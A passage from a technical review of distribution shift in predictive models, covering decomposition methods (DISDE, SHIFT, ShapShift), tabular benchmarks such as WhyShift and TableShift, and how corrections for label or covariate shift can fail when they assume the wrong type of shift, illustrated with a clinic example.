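Singh and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients at a San Francisco hospital and 53% on those with heart failure, with 3,750 patients in each group. Most of the drop came from the inputs. The means of nearly every variable differed significantly between the groups, so comparing means gave little guidance. In the decomposition, only two of the 16 diagnosis codes had high contributions, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to rank the two codes.

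In a second study, a model of public health insurance coverage was 84% accurate in Nebraska (3,000 people) and 66% accurate in Louisiana (6,000 people). Most of this drop came from the outcome relationship, and income contributed the most. Singh and colleagues suggest that living costs may differ between the states. Different eligibility rules could produce the same pattern, and the decomposition cannot distinguish the two explanations.

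### Subgroups with large losses

SHIFT, which Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, tests for groups whose severe losses an average would hide. The user first chooses the smallest group that matters and the largest acceptable rise in loss. SHIFT then has two stages:

1. It tests whether any sufficiently large group has lost more than the tolerance because of a covariate shift, and separately because of a concept shift. One part of the data is used to find the group that seems worst affected, and the rest to test whether its loss really exceeds the tolerance.
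2. If either test is significant, SHIFT tests whether a shift in a few variables would explain the losses to within the tolerance. It keeps every explanation that the data do not reject.

In the second stage, a non-significant test result counts in an explanation's favour, which is the reverse of how tests are usually read. SHIFT may therefore keep many poor explanations when there is little data. In large samples, if a correct explanation is among the candidates, SHIFT keeps it with a probability of at least 95%.

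A yes-or-no test needs less data than a full set of contributions, but it can still need thousands of examples. In a simulation with 8,000 examples from each dataset and a concept shift confined to one subgroup, SHIFT detected the shift in 56% of trials, a kernel test of conditional independence in 26%, and an MMD test in 6%. For a covariate shift in one variable, the rates were 94% for SHIFT, 0% for the kernel test and 46% for the MMD test.

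The most convincing case is a readmission model transferred from an academic hospital (7,468 records) to a safety-net hospital (6,515 records). Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. For both types of shift, SHIFT ranked the number of emergency department visits as the top explanation. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the covariate shift test was no longer significant.

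In the insurance data from Nebraska and Louisiana, SHIFT found that demographic variables could explain the losses. The earlier analysis could not have singled out age, sex or race, because it treated them as baseline variables. Singh and colleagues then compared three repairs by AUC, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Everyone | Group the original model served badly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 |
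| Retrained for everyone on all variables | 73.0 | 67.3 |
| Retrained on employment variables, as another method suggested | 73.0 | 64.9 |
| Updated for the affected group, using demographics | 74.8 | 67.7 |

The targeted update did best, but its 95% interval for everyone (72.8 to 76.8) overlaps that of full retraining (71.0 to 75.0). The comparison supports testing targeted repair. It is weaker evidence that SHIFT found the true cause, since retraining on other variables also recovered much of the loss.

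### Explaining predictions without labels

DISDE, the hierarchical decomposition and SHIFT all need target labels. ShapShift, which Bewley and colleagues introduced, needs only inputs and predictions, because it explains a change in the model's average prediction. It uses Shapley values to divide that change among factors taken from the splits of a decision tree. For a loan model, one factor might be the share of applicants who have a job, and another the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000.

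If the model is a single tree, the factors explain the whole change. For a forest, ShapShift analyses each tree and picks the one that leaves the least unexplained. For other models, it grows a substitute tree designed to leave little unexplained. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, an ordinary substitute tree with ten leaves left 73% of the change unexplained, compared with 8.1% for the purpose-built one. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, explanations with seven factors left less than 6% unexplained on average for every type of model tested.

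At the clinic, ShapShift could describe which kinds of scan raised the flag rate, but not whether the extra flags were correct. Bewley and colleagues note that the method could also explain the average of other quantities. With labels, an analyst could apply it to the loss, and a change in p(y|x) would appear in the unexplained part.

### From attribution to repair

An attribution describes where the loss arose under one way of dividing it. The choice of repair also depends on why the distribution changed and what the developer can alter. A conditional term of 6 points could come from a missing feature, as in West Virginia, or from a new way of recording outcomes. Adding the feature would address the first cause but might not help with the second. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the hierarchical decomposition, make a similar point about diagnoses. If diagnosis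 rates differ because the patients differ, retraining may help, but if they differ because clinicians document diagnoses differently, changing the records may be better.

The attribution is most useful for deciding what to investigate and which repairs to try first. The developer can then compare the candidate repairs on labelled target data, both overall and in the groups that matter. Repeatedly choosing repairs on the same data can make the chosen one look better than it is. Cai and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible in most reasonable uses, but a developer who tries many repairs should set aside some labelled target data for a final check.

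## How often the outcome relationship changes in tabular data

Running DISDE on many pairs of datasets gives some idea of how often a change in p(y|x) accounts for a drop in accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for tabular data (records with fixed columns such as age and occupation) in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*.

The WhyShift benchmark uses five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and their outcomes are whether a person earns at least $50,000, has changed address in the past year, or has public health insurance. The outcomes in the other two are whether a traffic accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes.

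Earlier tabular benchmarks mostly compared demographic groups. To check how much p(y|x) differs between such groups, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group in each dataset (white men, for example) and tested it on the smallest (non-white women). They then computed

relative regret = (target error of this model) / (lowest target error of any model of the same kind) − 1

The regret was small, so a model trained on the first group did nearly as well on the second group as a model trained on the second group. Liu and colleagues therefore turned to shifts between places and years.

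### Seven shifts compared

The study compared 22 methods, with up to 200 configurations each, on seven source-target pairs chosen to cover a wide range of concept shift. Overall, it included over 86,000 model configurations. The drops and shares below are for the best XGBoost model. The share due to concept shift is DISDE's conditional term divided by the total drop.

| Task | Shift | Accuracy lost | Due to concept shift | R² |
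|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | 2010 to 2017, New York | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
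| Income | younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

In five of the six natural shifts, changes in both the inputs and the outcome relationship contributed to the loss. Concept shift lowered the income model's performance by about 9.2 points in Puerto Rico, but lowered the insurance model's by only about 0.8 points between 2010 and 2017. The researchers constructed the age shift by sampling 80% of the source from younger people and 80% of the target from older ones. Because age is one of the model's features, this sampling leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so the correct share of the loss to attribute to concept shift is 0%.

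### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

R² in the table measures how well a straight line predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, across all methods and configurations. Earlier work, mostly on images, had found a strong linear relationship, known as "accuracy on the line". In this table, the relationship is fairly strong for the two shifts with little concept shift and weak for most of the others.

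Suppose half of the people in the source data are type A, 80% of whom have the outcome, and half are type B, 60% of whom have it. Model 1 predicts the outcome for everyone and is 70% accurate. Model 2 predicts it only for type A and is 60% accurate. If type A falls to 20% of the target data and nothing else changes, the accuracies become 64% and 48%, so model 1 stays ahead. If instead the mix stays the same but the outcome rate among type B falls to 30%, the accuracies become 55% and 75%, so model 2 moves ahead. Under concept shift, a model can lose accuracy on the target because it fitted the source well.

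The pattern is based on seven shifts and holds only loosely. The taxi shift had the largest share of concept shift but a higher R² than the other four shifts between places.

The ranking of the 22 methods also changed from shift to shift. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost did well on the target in six of the seven shifts, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods, so their advantage probably came from fitting the source better. Distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, did well in some shifts and poorly in others. It improved when the researchers used labelled target data to choose its settings. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, compares about 10,000 models trained this way and reports that the type of model mattered more than the set of distributions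 it was trained to withstand.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, including hospital readmission and loan repayment, and found a linear trend between source and target accuracy with a correlation of 0.81. This seems to contradict WhyShift, but the correlation pools the tasks. Some outcomes are easier to predict than others in both source and target, which produces a trend even if the order of the models changes within every task. WhyShift calculates R² across models on a single source-target pair, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

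### How many drops concept shift explains

Each WhyShift source has several possible targets, which gives 169 natural pairs across the chosen settings. Among pairs that lost more than eight points of accuracy, concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction instead gives 80% and says that all 169 pairs lost more than eight points. The second statement cannot be right, because the paper's counts for each source imply that at most 105 pairs lost even five points.

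The share of a drop attributed to concept shift depends on the shared distribution used in the decomposition. In the previous section's worked example, two reasonable choices gave shares of 33% and 40%. About 17% of the large drops fell between the two thresholds, with 50% to 60% of their size attributed to concept shift. A different shared distribution could reclassify many of these close cases, but it would probably not overturn the majority. Singh and colleagues, whose hierarchical decomposition uses no shared distribution, also attributed most of the drop between Nebraska and Louisiana to the outcome relationship.

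The effect of relying on XGBoost is harder to assess. XGBoost served as both the predictor and the domain classifier, and DISDE overstates concept shift when the domain classifier is weak.

WhyShift has 22 settings, with more source states than the chosen seven. The table totals the results for pairs that lost more than five points. It leaves out the accidents setting with California as the source, for which the paper reports 31 pairs but only 13 targets.

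| Task | Features | Pairs that lost over 5 points | Mostly due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 9 | 69 | 67 (97%) |
| Public insurance, between states | 18 | 115 | 104 (90%) |
| Change of address, between states | 21 | 99 | 84 (85%) |
| Accidents, between states | 47 | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Taxi rides, between cities | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Public insurance, between years | 18 | 4 | 0 |

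Nearly nine in ten of these pairs are moves between US states within one survey, and up to 50 pairs share the same source state, so the evidence is much narrower than it would seem from the number of pairs. It is strong for moves between states in census data. For accidents, the result depends on the source state. Concept shift dominated in all seven large drops from Texas, but in only two of seven from Florida and three of 11 from Minnesota. Changes in the inputs dominated all four large drops over time.

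The counts also leave out moves that caused little loss. The census tasks include 600 moves between states, and fewer than half of them caused a loss of more than five points. On TableShift's three regional tasks, which cover income, food stamps and voting, models lost only 1.3 to 2.6 points, perhaps because each model learned from several regions. These losses were small even though Gardner and colleagues had excluded tasks without a significant drop. Concept shift thus explains most of the large losses between states, but a typical move does not cause one.

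In the four datasets with more than a handful of pairs, the share of pairs dominated by concept shift falls as the number of features rises. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that tabular data often lack variables that affect the outcome. But there are only four datasets, and extra features also reduce the overlap between source and target inputs, which leads DISDE to assign more of the loss to new inputs.

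By August 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) had retitled the paper *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* and extended it to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept shift was still the most common type of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

In the hospital readmission data that Singh and colleagues studied, most of the drop in performance came from changes in the inputs rather than in the outcome relationship. Gardner and colleagues state that almost all real shifts mix changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x), but they did not set out to separate these changes.

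### How a missing variable produces concept shift

Let u be a variable that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. The relationship that a model can learn from x is an average over u:

p(y|x) = Σ_u p(y|x, u) p(u|x)

If u becomes more or less common among people with the same x, p(y|x) changes even when p(y|x, u) does not.

Suppose that among graduates in office jobs, 70% of fluent English speakers earn over $50,000, compared with 30% of those who aren't fluent. In a place where 95% of these graduates are fluent, 68% earn over $50,000, but in a place where 30% are fluent, only 42% do. A model trained on data from the first place without the language variable predicts a high income for all of them, so its accuracy falls from 68% to 42% in the second. A model with the variable predicts a high income only for fluent speakers and is 70% accurate in both places. The change in the share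 of fluent speakers is therefore a concept shift for the first model and a covariate shift for the second.

Adding a variable helps only if a model can learn its effect from the source data. The lecture *Week 2* (2025) gives the example of rent, which averages $3,075 for a one-bedroom flat in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A model trained only on Manhattan flats would gain nothing from a city column, because every row would have the same value. English proficiency varies among Californians, so a model trained in California can learn how it relates to income.

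### The English proficiency repair

To explain the drop between California and Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues searched for the people whose outcomes differed most:

1. Weight 20,000 Californian and 4,000 Puerto Rican records towards their shared distribution, as in DISDE.
2. Fit one income model to the weighted Californian records and another to the Puerto Rican ones.
3. Fit a shallow decision tree to the absolute difference between the two models' predictions. Its branches describe the groups with the largest differences.

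The largest differences were among college-educated people in business and educational jobs. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so the researchers added a feature for English proficiency from the census survey. The drop shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, and accuracy in Puerto Rico rose for all the methods. The same feature made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

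The repair is impressive, but despite the small drop in accuracy, the repaired model was still less accurate in Puerto Rico than predicting an income below $50,000 for everyone. That constant prediction would be 89% accurate, because only 11% of the Puerto Ricans in the data earned at least $50,000, while the repaired model was about 80% accurate. Its predictions still reflected incomes in California, where about 41% of people in the data earned at least $50,000.

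The repair also does not establish that language caused the original drop. If Californians with limited English tend to earn less, the model will predict lower incomes for many Puerto Ricans. Those predictions would usually be right even if Puerto Ricans earned less because of the island's different economy. Liu and colleagues present the case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

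DISDE could also count pure label shift as concept shift, but label shift cannot fully explain this drop. Under pure label shift, the model's error rates among high earners and among low earners would stay the same. Given the model's 81.4% accuracy in California, the fall in the share of high earners from 41% to 11% could lower accuracy by at most 9.6 points, and only if the model had recognized every high earner in California.

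Label frequencies may still matter in many tabular shifts. In TableShift, source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Label frequencies usually change under covariate and concept shift too, so this result does not show that the shifts were label shifts. Methods designed for label shift did not reduce the accuracy losses, but they had no target data to estimate the new frequencies from.

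A second repair used labels from Puerto Rico. For five types of model, adding 250 records from the affected group to the training data raised accuracy more than adding 250 random Puerto Rican records. Finding that group also requires labels. With only 100 to 300 from Puerto Rico, boosted trees overfitted, so the researchers used a random forest instead.

### Recorded traits in replicated experiments

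Replicated experiments provide independent evidence on missing variables. In the 680 psychology studies described earlier, Jin and colleagues adjusted for participants' recorded traits, including income and political ideology, but could not account for the differences between sites.

Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, estimated how much of the gap between an original study and its replication such traits explain. They reweighted the replication's participants until their average traits matched those in the original study, then re-estimated the effect. For example, if the original effect is 0.40, the replication finds 0.20, and reweighting raises the replication's estimate to 0.22, the traits explain 0.02 of the 0.20 gap. The researchers then matched the participants' intermediate responses to the treatment,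 allowed for sampling error and publication bias, and treated the rest of the gap as residual.

In an analysis of behavioural experiments, recorded traits and intermediate responses often explained very little of the difference between original and replication results. This undermines a common type of explanation for failed replications, for example that the second sample contained more women. Some experiments were too noisy to support a conclusion, while others gave strong evidence that a reliable replication would have to account for further variables.

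Evidence from outside psychology is mixed. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments by Lu and others, in which changes in recorded traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. They also cite Kern and others, who found, by contrast, that adjusted estimates were correct on average over several sites. Errors at individual sites can cancel out in such an average, so there could still be substantial concept shift at each site.

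These studies support the idea that routinely recorded variables miss much of what differs between places. They are less direct evidence about predictive models because they concern treatment effects and because the unexplained part can include differences in how a laboratory ran the experiment. A large unexplained part also does not mean that the outcome relationship changed much, as the standardized comparison of the 680 studies showed.

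### Images and text

Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be less common in images and text than in tabular data, because the pixels or words usually contain most of what a person needs to assign the label. A photograph of a cat should be labeled "cat" in any country, unless the labels are very noisy, but two people with the same census record can have very different incomes.

This argument is convincing for labels that people assign by looking at the input, but WhyShift contains no images or text to test it. The important distinction seems to be whether the input determines the label, not whether the data are tabular. A satellite image does not fully determine how wealthy a village is, and a scan does not determine whether a patient will fall ill next month. Models for such tasks can lack relevant variables, just as a census model can. But a table that records every criterion for a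 benefit could determine eligibility exactly, and p(y|x) would then change only if the rules did.

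## What happens when the wrong type of shift is corrected

Importance weighting and prior correction both run on unlabelled target data, so a developer can apply either without knowing what type of shift has occurred. Each produces a definite result even when its assumption about the shift is wrong. A correction that does not fit the shift can make the model worse, although one that fits can help, as weighting did on the mixed MNIST and USPS digits.

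### A new scanner mistaken for an outbreak

Suppose the clinic's flag rate has risen from 18% to 34% because of the new scanner, and prevalence is still 10%. Black box shift estimation attributes every extra flag to extra disease and puts prevalence at 30%. Prior correction then multiplies each patient's odds of illness by

(0.30/0.10) / (0.70/0.90) = 3.86

The correction raises a predicted risk of 25% to 56%. It also raises the risk predicted for flagged patients from 50% to 79%, although only 26% of them are ill. The Brier score rises from 0.095 to 0.172. If the clinic considers a biopsy worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 60% and uses the corrected model, it will send 340 of every 1,000 patients for one, and 250 of them will be healthy.

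Nothing in the output warns the staff. The corrected probabilities average 30%, which agrees with the estimated prevalence. A larger sample would not help either, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. If the scanner changes only the false-positive rate, the estimated prevalence is too high by

(1 − prevalence) × (rise in false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − old false-positive rate)

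At the clinic, each extra percentage point of false positives adds about 1.1 points to the estimate. The problem is worst for rare diseases. At a true prevalence of 1%, a one-point rise in false positives would more than double the estimate, to 2.2%.

### New weights on old labels

Importance weighting keeps the old label on every source example, and after a concept shift some of those labels are out of date. When the new strain reached the clinic, the distribution of scans did not change, so every weight would be 1 and retraining would reproduce the old model. The weighted estimate of its accuracy would still be 90%, although its true accuracy had fallen to 78%.

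Weighting can make predictions worse if the inputs shift too. Suppose a simple model has to give every patient the same answer. In the source, 20% of patients are type A, and 90% of these are ill, compared with 20% of type B. Overall, 34% are ill, so the model answers "healthy". In the target, 70% of patients are type A, but a vaccine has cut their illness rate to 20%. Weighting the source to match the new mix of types makes 69% of it appear ill, so the model's answer changes to "ill". Only 20% of target patients are ill, so weighting reduces the model's accuracy from 80% to 20%. The example is extreme, and a model flexible enough to treat the two types separately would be wrong about type A with or without weights.

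In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, two methods that assumed the wrong type of shift gave very different estimates of how much a model's accuracy changed. The model predicted COVID-19 test results. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target data, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did, as if a new variant were more harmful to older people. The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 percentage points between source and target. A covariate shift method estimated the difference at 1.6 points, and black box shift estimation gave 26.3.

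Unrecorded causes create a similar problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies how to evaluate predictions when the data have shifted and only some source cases have labels. Its simulations include a hidden variable that affects both the outcome and which cases receive a label. Every estimator became more biased as the hidden variable's influence increased. Two estimators were the most robust when that influence was mild to moderate, but all of them degraded when it was large.

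### Aligned representations when class frequencies differ

Methods such as DANN learn features that have the same distribution in source and target. If the disease has spread, this goal conflicts with accuracy, because a model using these features must flag the same share of patients in both datasets. A model that makes no errors on the source flags the 10% of patients who are ill there. It then also flags 10% of patients in the target, where 30% are ill, so it misses at least two thirds of them. Whatever share a model flags, its error rates on the source and the target must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

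Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general bound of this kind for two-class problems. They measured the distance d between two distributions by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. Let Y be the label and Z the learned representation, with subscripts S and T for source and target, and let ε be the error rate. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representations, then

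ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]²

The proof has four steps:

1. The predictions depend only on Z, so the source and target predictions cannot be further apart than the representations.
2. By the triangle inequality, d(Y_S, Y_T) is at most the distance from source labels to source predictions, plus the distance between the two sets of predictions, plus the distance from target predictions to target labels.
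3. The distance between labels and predictions within one dataset is at most the square root of the error rate there.
4. Therefore √ε_S + √ε_T is at least d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T), and squaring gives the bound.

Better alignment shrinks the last term, which raises the minimum total error. With perfect alignment at the clinic, the bound is only 2.3 points, compared with 20 from counting flags. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. The fact that it rises with alignment matters more than its size, because this proves that a method can improve on its own objective while its target error rises.

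Alignment can cause errors even when both datasets have the same class frequencies. In another example by Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ classifies both datasets perfectly. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns them exactly, but the label is then 1 above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any rule that classifies an aligned source point correctly will misclassify the target point at the same position, so its error rates on the two datasets always add up to 100%. The bound is zero here because half of the labels are 1 in both datasets.

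They also trained DANN to transfer between collections of handwritten digits and house numbers. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although differences in how the digits look across collections may account for some of the decline. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples where ordinary training on the source beats alignment even under covariate shift, particularly when the source and target inputs partly overlap. Alignment can discard information that the label depends on, and nobody can measure that loss without target labels.

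### Thirteen adaptation methods under label shift

The bound covers only methods that align representations. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods. Some align representations, some train the model on its own labels for target examples (self-training), and others adjust a few of a trained model's parameters to the target data.

The benchmark has 14 datasets: 11 of images, two of tabular records and one of online comments. They provide 56 source-target pairs, most of which differ naturally in p(x|y), for example because the images come from different hospitals. These datasets have little or no label shift, so the researchers simulated it by resampling the target. They used five levels of severity, from no added shift to severe, with two random draws at each. This gave 560 pairs, and the researchers trained over 30,000 models on them.

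The adaptation methods often beat a model trained only on source data when there was little or no label shift, but most did worse than that model when label shift was severe. On images, the only exception was Noisy Student, a self-training method.

Garg and colleagues then added two steps to each method:

1. In every round of training, resample the source so that its classes are equally common, and do the same for the target using the model's own predicted labels.
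2. After training, estimate the target's class frequencies with a variant of black box shift estimation, and multiply the model's class probabilities by them.

These steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the label shift was large, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when there was none. The second step slightly hurt a few methods when the shift was small. On the online comments, reweighting raised the average accuracy of a model trained only on the source from 86.8% to 89.1%. DANN with the same reweighting reached 88.8%, so adaptation did not help there.

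The estimator in the second step assumes that p(x|y) is fixed, which is false for most of these pairs. The gains are therefore good evidence that a correction can help when its assumption is only roughly true. But in 13 of the 56 original pairs, the target is held-out data from the source itself. Resampling turns these into pure label shifts, where the assumption holds, so the averages somewhat overstate the benefit for the other pairs.

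The simulation also drew class frequencies at random, so they were unrelated to changes in how members of each class look. In real data, one cause often changes both. Garg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive tests changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus.

Choosing when to stop training was also difficult. The researchers used accuracy on held-out source data. Using target labels instead changed the results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, where this choice can matter as much as the correction.

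### Prevalence estimates under several types of shift

In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) studied quantification, where the goal is to estimate class frequencies themselves. They trained six methods on 5,000 Amazon reviews and used them to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They varied that share, the mix of books and electronics, or both.

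The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, of three of the methods, all trained on data with 50% positive reviews. The first method averages the classifier's predicted probabilities, which is right if p(y|x) has not changed. The error-rate formula that gave the clinic's 30% and the EM method by Saerens and colleagues both assume label shift.

| Positive reviews | Rise in share of books | Average probability | Error-rate formula | EM method |
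|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 50% | 0 points | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Rise to 75% | 0 points | 9.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Stay at 50% | 50 points | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Rise to 75% | 50 points | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Stay at 50% | 100 points | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Rise to 75% | 100 points | 21.3 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

When the mix of products changed by half and the positive share also changed, the EM method was still the most accurate of the three, but only slightly more accurate than the error-rate formula. When only the mix changed by half, the EM method's error was less than 2 points higher than that of the average probability. After a complete switch from electronics to books, the EM method estimated a change of about 20 points in the positive share when none had occurred. When both the product mix and the positive share changed completely, every method's error was nearly as large as the 25 points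 that would result from assuming no change.

González and colleagues say the EM method performs best when the product mix and the positive share change together. Their results support this for moderate changes in the mix, but not for a complete switch from electronics to books.

Another experiment changed only the number of positive book reviews. This altered what a typical positive review looked like, and the methods that adjust for label shift became less accurate. Counting the classifier's predictions without adjustment became more accurate, by luck. When positive reviews were rare, this count would normally have been too high, but most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, which the classifier more often labelled negative by mistake, so the two errors partly cancelled. An unadjusted estimate can therefore look reliable in one deployment for reasons that will not apply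 to the next.

González and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was robust to every type of shift, and that there is no general way to identify the type reliably. They also simulated concept shift by changing how many stars a review needs to count as positive. The reviews stay the same, so no method can adjust for the change without new labels. If the training data count two stars or more as positive and the five ratings are equally common, 80% of reviews are positive. If users later count only five stars as positive, the true share is 20%, but a method that perfectly estimates the share under the old definition will still give 80%.

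### Sparse joint shift and its critics

One response is to assume less. Under sparse joint shift, which Chen and colleagues proposed, the labels and a few features can change together, as age and infection did in the COVID-19 simulation. Their algorithm, SEES, chooses a weight w(x, y) that depends only on the label and a few features, so that the weighted source inputs match the target inputs. It then estimates the model's accuracy on the weighted source data. SEES-c handles continuous features, while SEES-d handles discrete ones and searches over possible sets of shifted features.

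In the COVID-19 simulation, SEES-d correctly identified age as the shifted feature and estimated the accuracy difference at 16.7 points, close to the true 15.5. In further simulations, its error fell as the samples grew, while the errors of the label shift and covariate shift methods barely changed because more data cannot correct a wrong assumption about the type of shift. However, SEES was slightly less accurate than black box shift estimation under pure label shift, and its error grew as more features shifted.

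On real shifts, the typical errors in the estimated accuracy difference were as follows, in percentage points.

| Task | SEES-c | SEES-d | Label shift method | Covariate shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c was the most accurate each time, though SEES-d did no better than the label shift method on insurance. The covariate shift method's poor result on insurance is surprising, because changes in the inputs accounted for most of the large performance losses over time on insurance data in WhyShift. If the method's estimated weights were inaccurate, as they may have been, it would have failed even though it was the right type of correction.

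Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, examined the theory and found problems in both algorithms. SEES chooses the shifted features partly by how well the weighted source inputs match the target inputs. A better match is not evidence of a better model of the shift, because a covariate shift model can always match the inputs exactly, whatever has happened to the labels. Sparse joint shift for one set of features also implies it for every larger set that contains them, so a larger set can always fit at least as well. SEES-d also judges different candidate sets by their fit to different groups of features. When the real shift does not satisfy the sparse joint shift assumption exactly, those scores are not comparable and the search may miss the best solution.

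Tasche nevertheless calls the approach promising, suggests repairs to the algorithms and derives a correction for individual predictions. If z stands for the shifted features,

q(y|x) = [q(y|z)/p(y|z)] p(y|x) / Σ_y′ [q(y′|z)/p(y′|z)] p(y′|x)

This is the formula of Saerens and colleagues with a separate prior for each value of z. In the COVID-19 simulation, it multiplies the odds of infection by 6 for older people and by 1.5 for younger ones. If the two age groups are equally large, an ordinary prior correction would multiply everyone's odds by 2.8, which undercorrects for older people and overcorrects for younger ones.

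*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) narrows sparse joint shift to this kind of case, in which p(y|z) changes but the remaining features keep their distribution given y and z. Another relaxation, generalized label shift, comes from *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020). It requires only that each class keep the same distribution in some learned representation, even if the raw inputs differ. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) recommends this assumption for settings where ordinary label shift is too restrictive. But a weaker assumption does not guarantee a better method, and the two methods in RLSbench built on generalized label shift often did worse than training on the source alone when label shift was severe.

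None of these assumptions would help the clinic if the new scanner changed the whole image. No small set of features would account for the shift, and the clinic could not tell from unlabelled scans whether some learned representation of them had stayed stable.

### The case for an approximate correction

Without target labels, a developer has to assume something about how the data shifted. Leaving the model unchanged also relies on an assumption, because its old probabilities are right only if p(y|x) has not changed. A developer who does nothing because they doubt label shift is therefore in effect assuming covariate shift.

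A correction can also help a lot when its assumption is only approximately true. Suppose the disease's prevalence among the clinic's patients really has tripled to 30%, and a minor change to the scanner has raised the false-positive rate from 10% to 15%. The true risk for flagged patients is now 72%. The uncorrected model predicts 50% and the corrected one 82.5%, so the correction roughly halves the error even though its assumption is false. If the false-positive rate had risen to 20%, the true risk would be 66% and the corrected prediction 85%. The uncorrected prediction would still be 50%, so the correction would slightly increase the error even though prevalence really had risen.

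This matches the results from RLSbench and from the Amazon reviews. Correcting for label shift helps when class frequencies have changed a lot and the appearance of each class has changed little. It is reasonable to expect these conditions when a clinic keeps using the same scanner during an epidemic, but not in the month after it replaces its equipment.

Recent evidence does not settle how often the condition holds. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a more accurate estimator than the best maximum-likelihood methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but assumes that p(x|y) is fixed. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for the observed robustness of maximum-likelihood estimates, but it also assumes label shift. The 2026 simulations by Leest and colleagues are a more direct test. When two causes were present, both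 single-type methods did worse than assuming no change.

### Checking a correction with a few labels

Chen and colleagues suggest using a few target labels as a natural next step for their method. At the clinic, a few diagnoses would help staff distinguish between the possible causes, and staff could also use the diagnoses to correct the model directly. Suppose they diagnose 20 randomly chosen flagged patients and replace the model's prediction for all flagged patients with the share of those 20 who are ill. The table gives the expected Brier score of each option, where lower is better.

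| Cause | No correction | Label shift correction | Share ill among 20 flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease spread | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| New scanner | 0.095 | 0.172 | 0.079 |
| Referrals changed | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.097 |

The label shift correction is best by a small margin when its assumption holds, and the worst of the three otherwise. Recalibrating with the 20 diagnoses is never far from the best option and requires no assumption about the type of shift, but the diagnoses must come from a random sample of current flagged patients. The clinic's model is also unusually easy to recalibrate because it has only two possible outputs, and a model with many classes or finely graded risks would need more labels. In that case, a developer could start with a standard correction and keep it only if it improves predictions on the labelled cases, checking each important group of patients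 separately. This check could have revealed that the fairness adjustment in intensive care failed in the heart units.

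## Detecting shift in language model deployments

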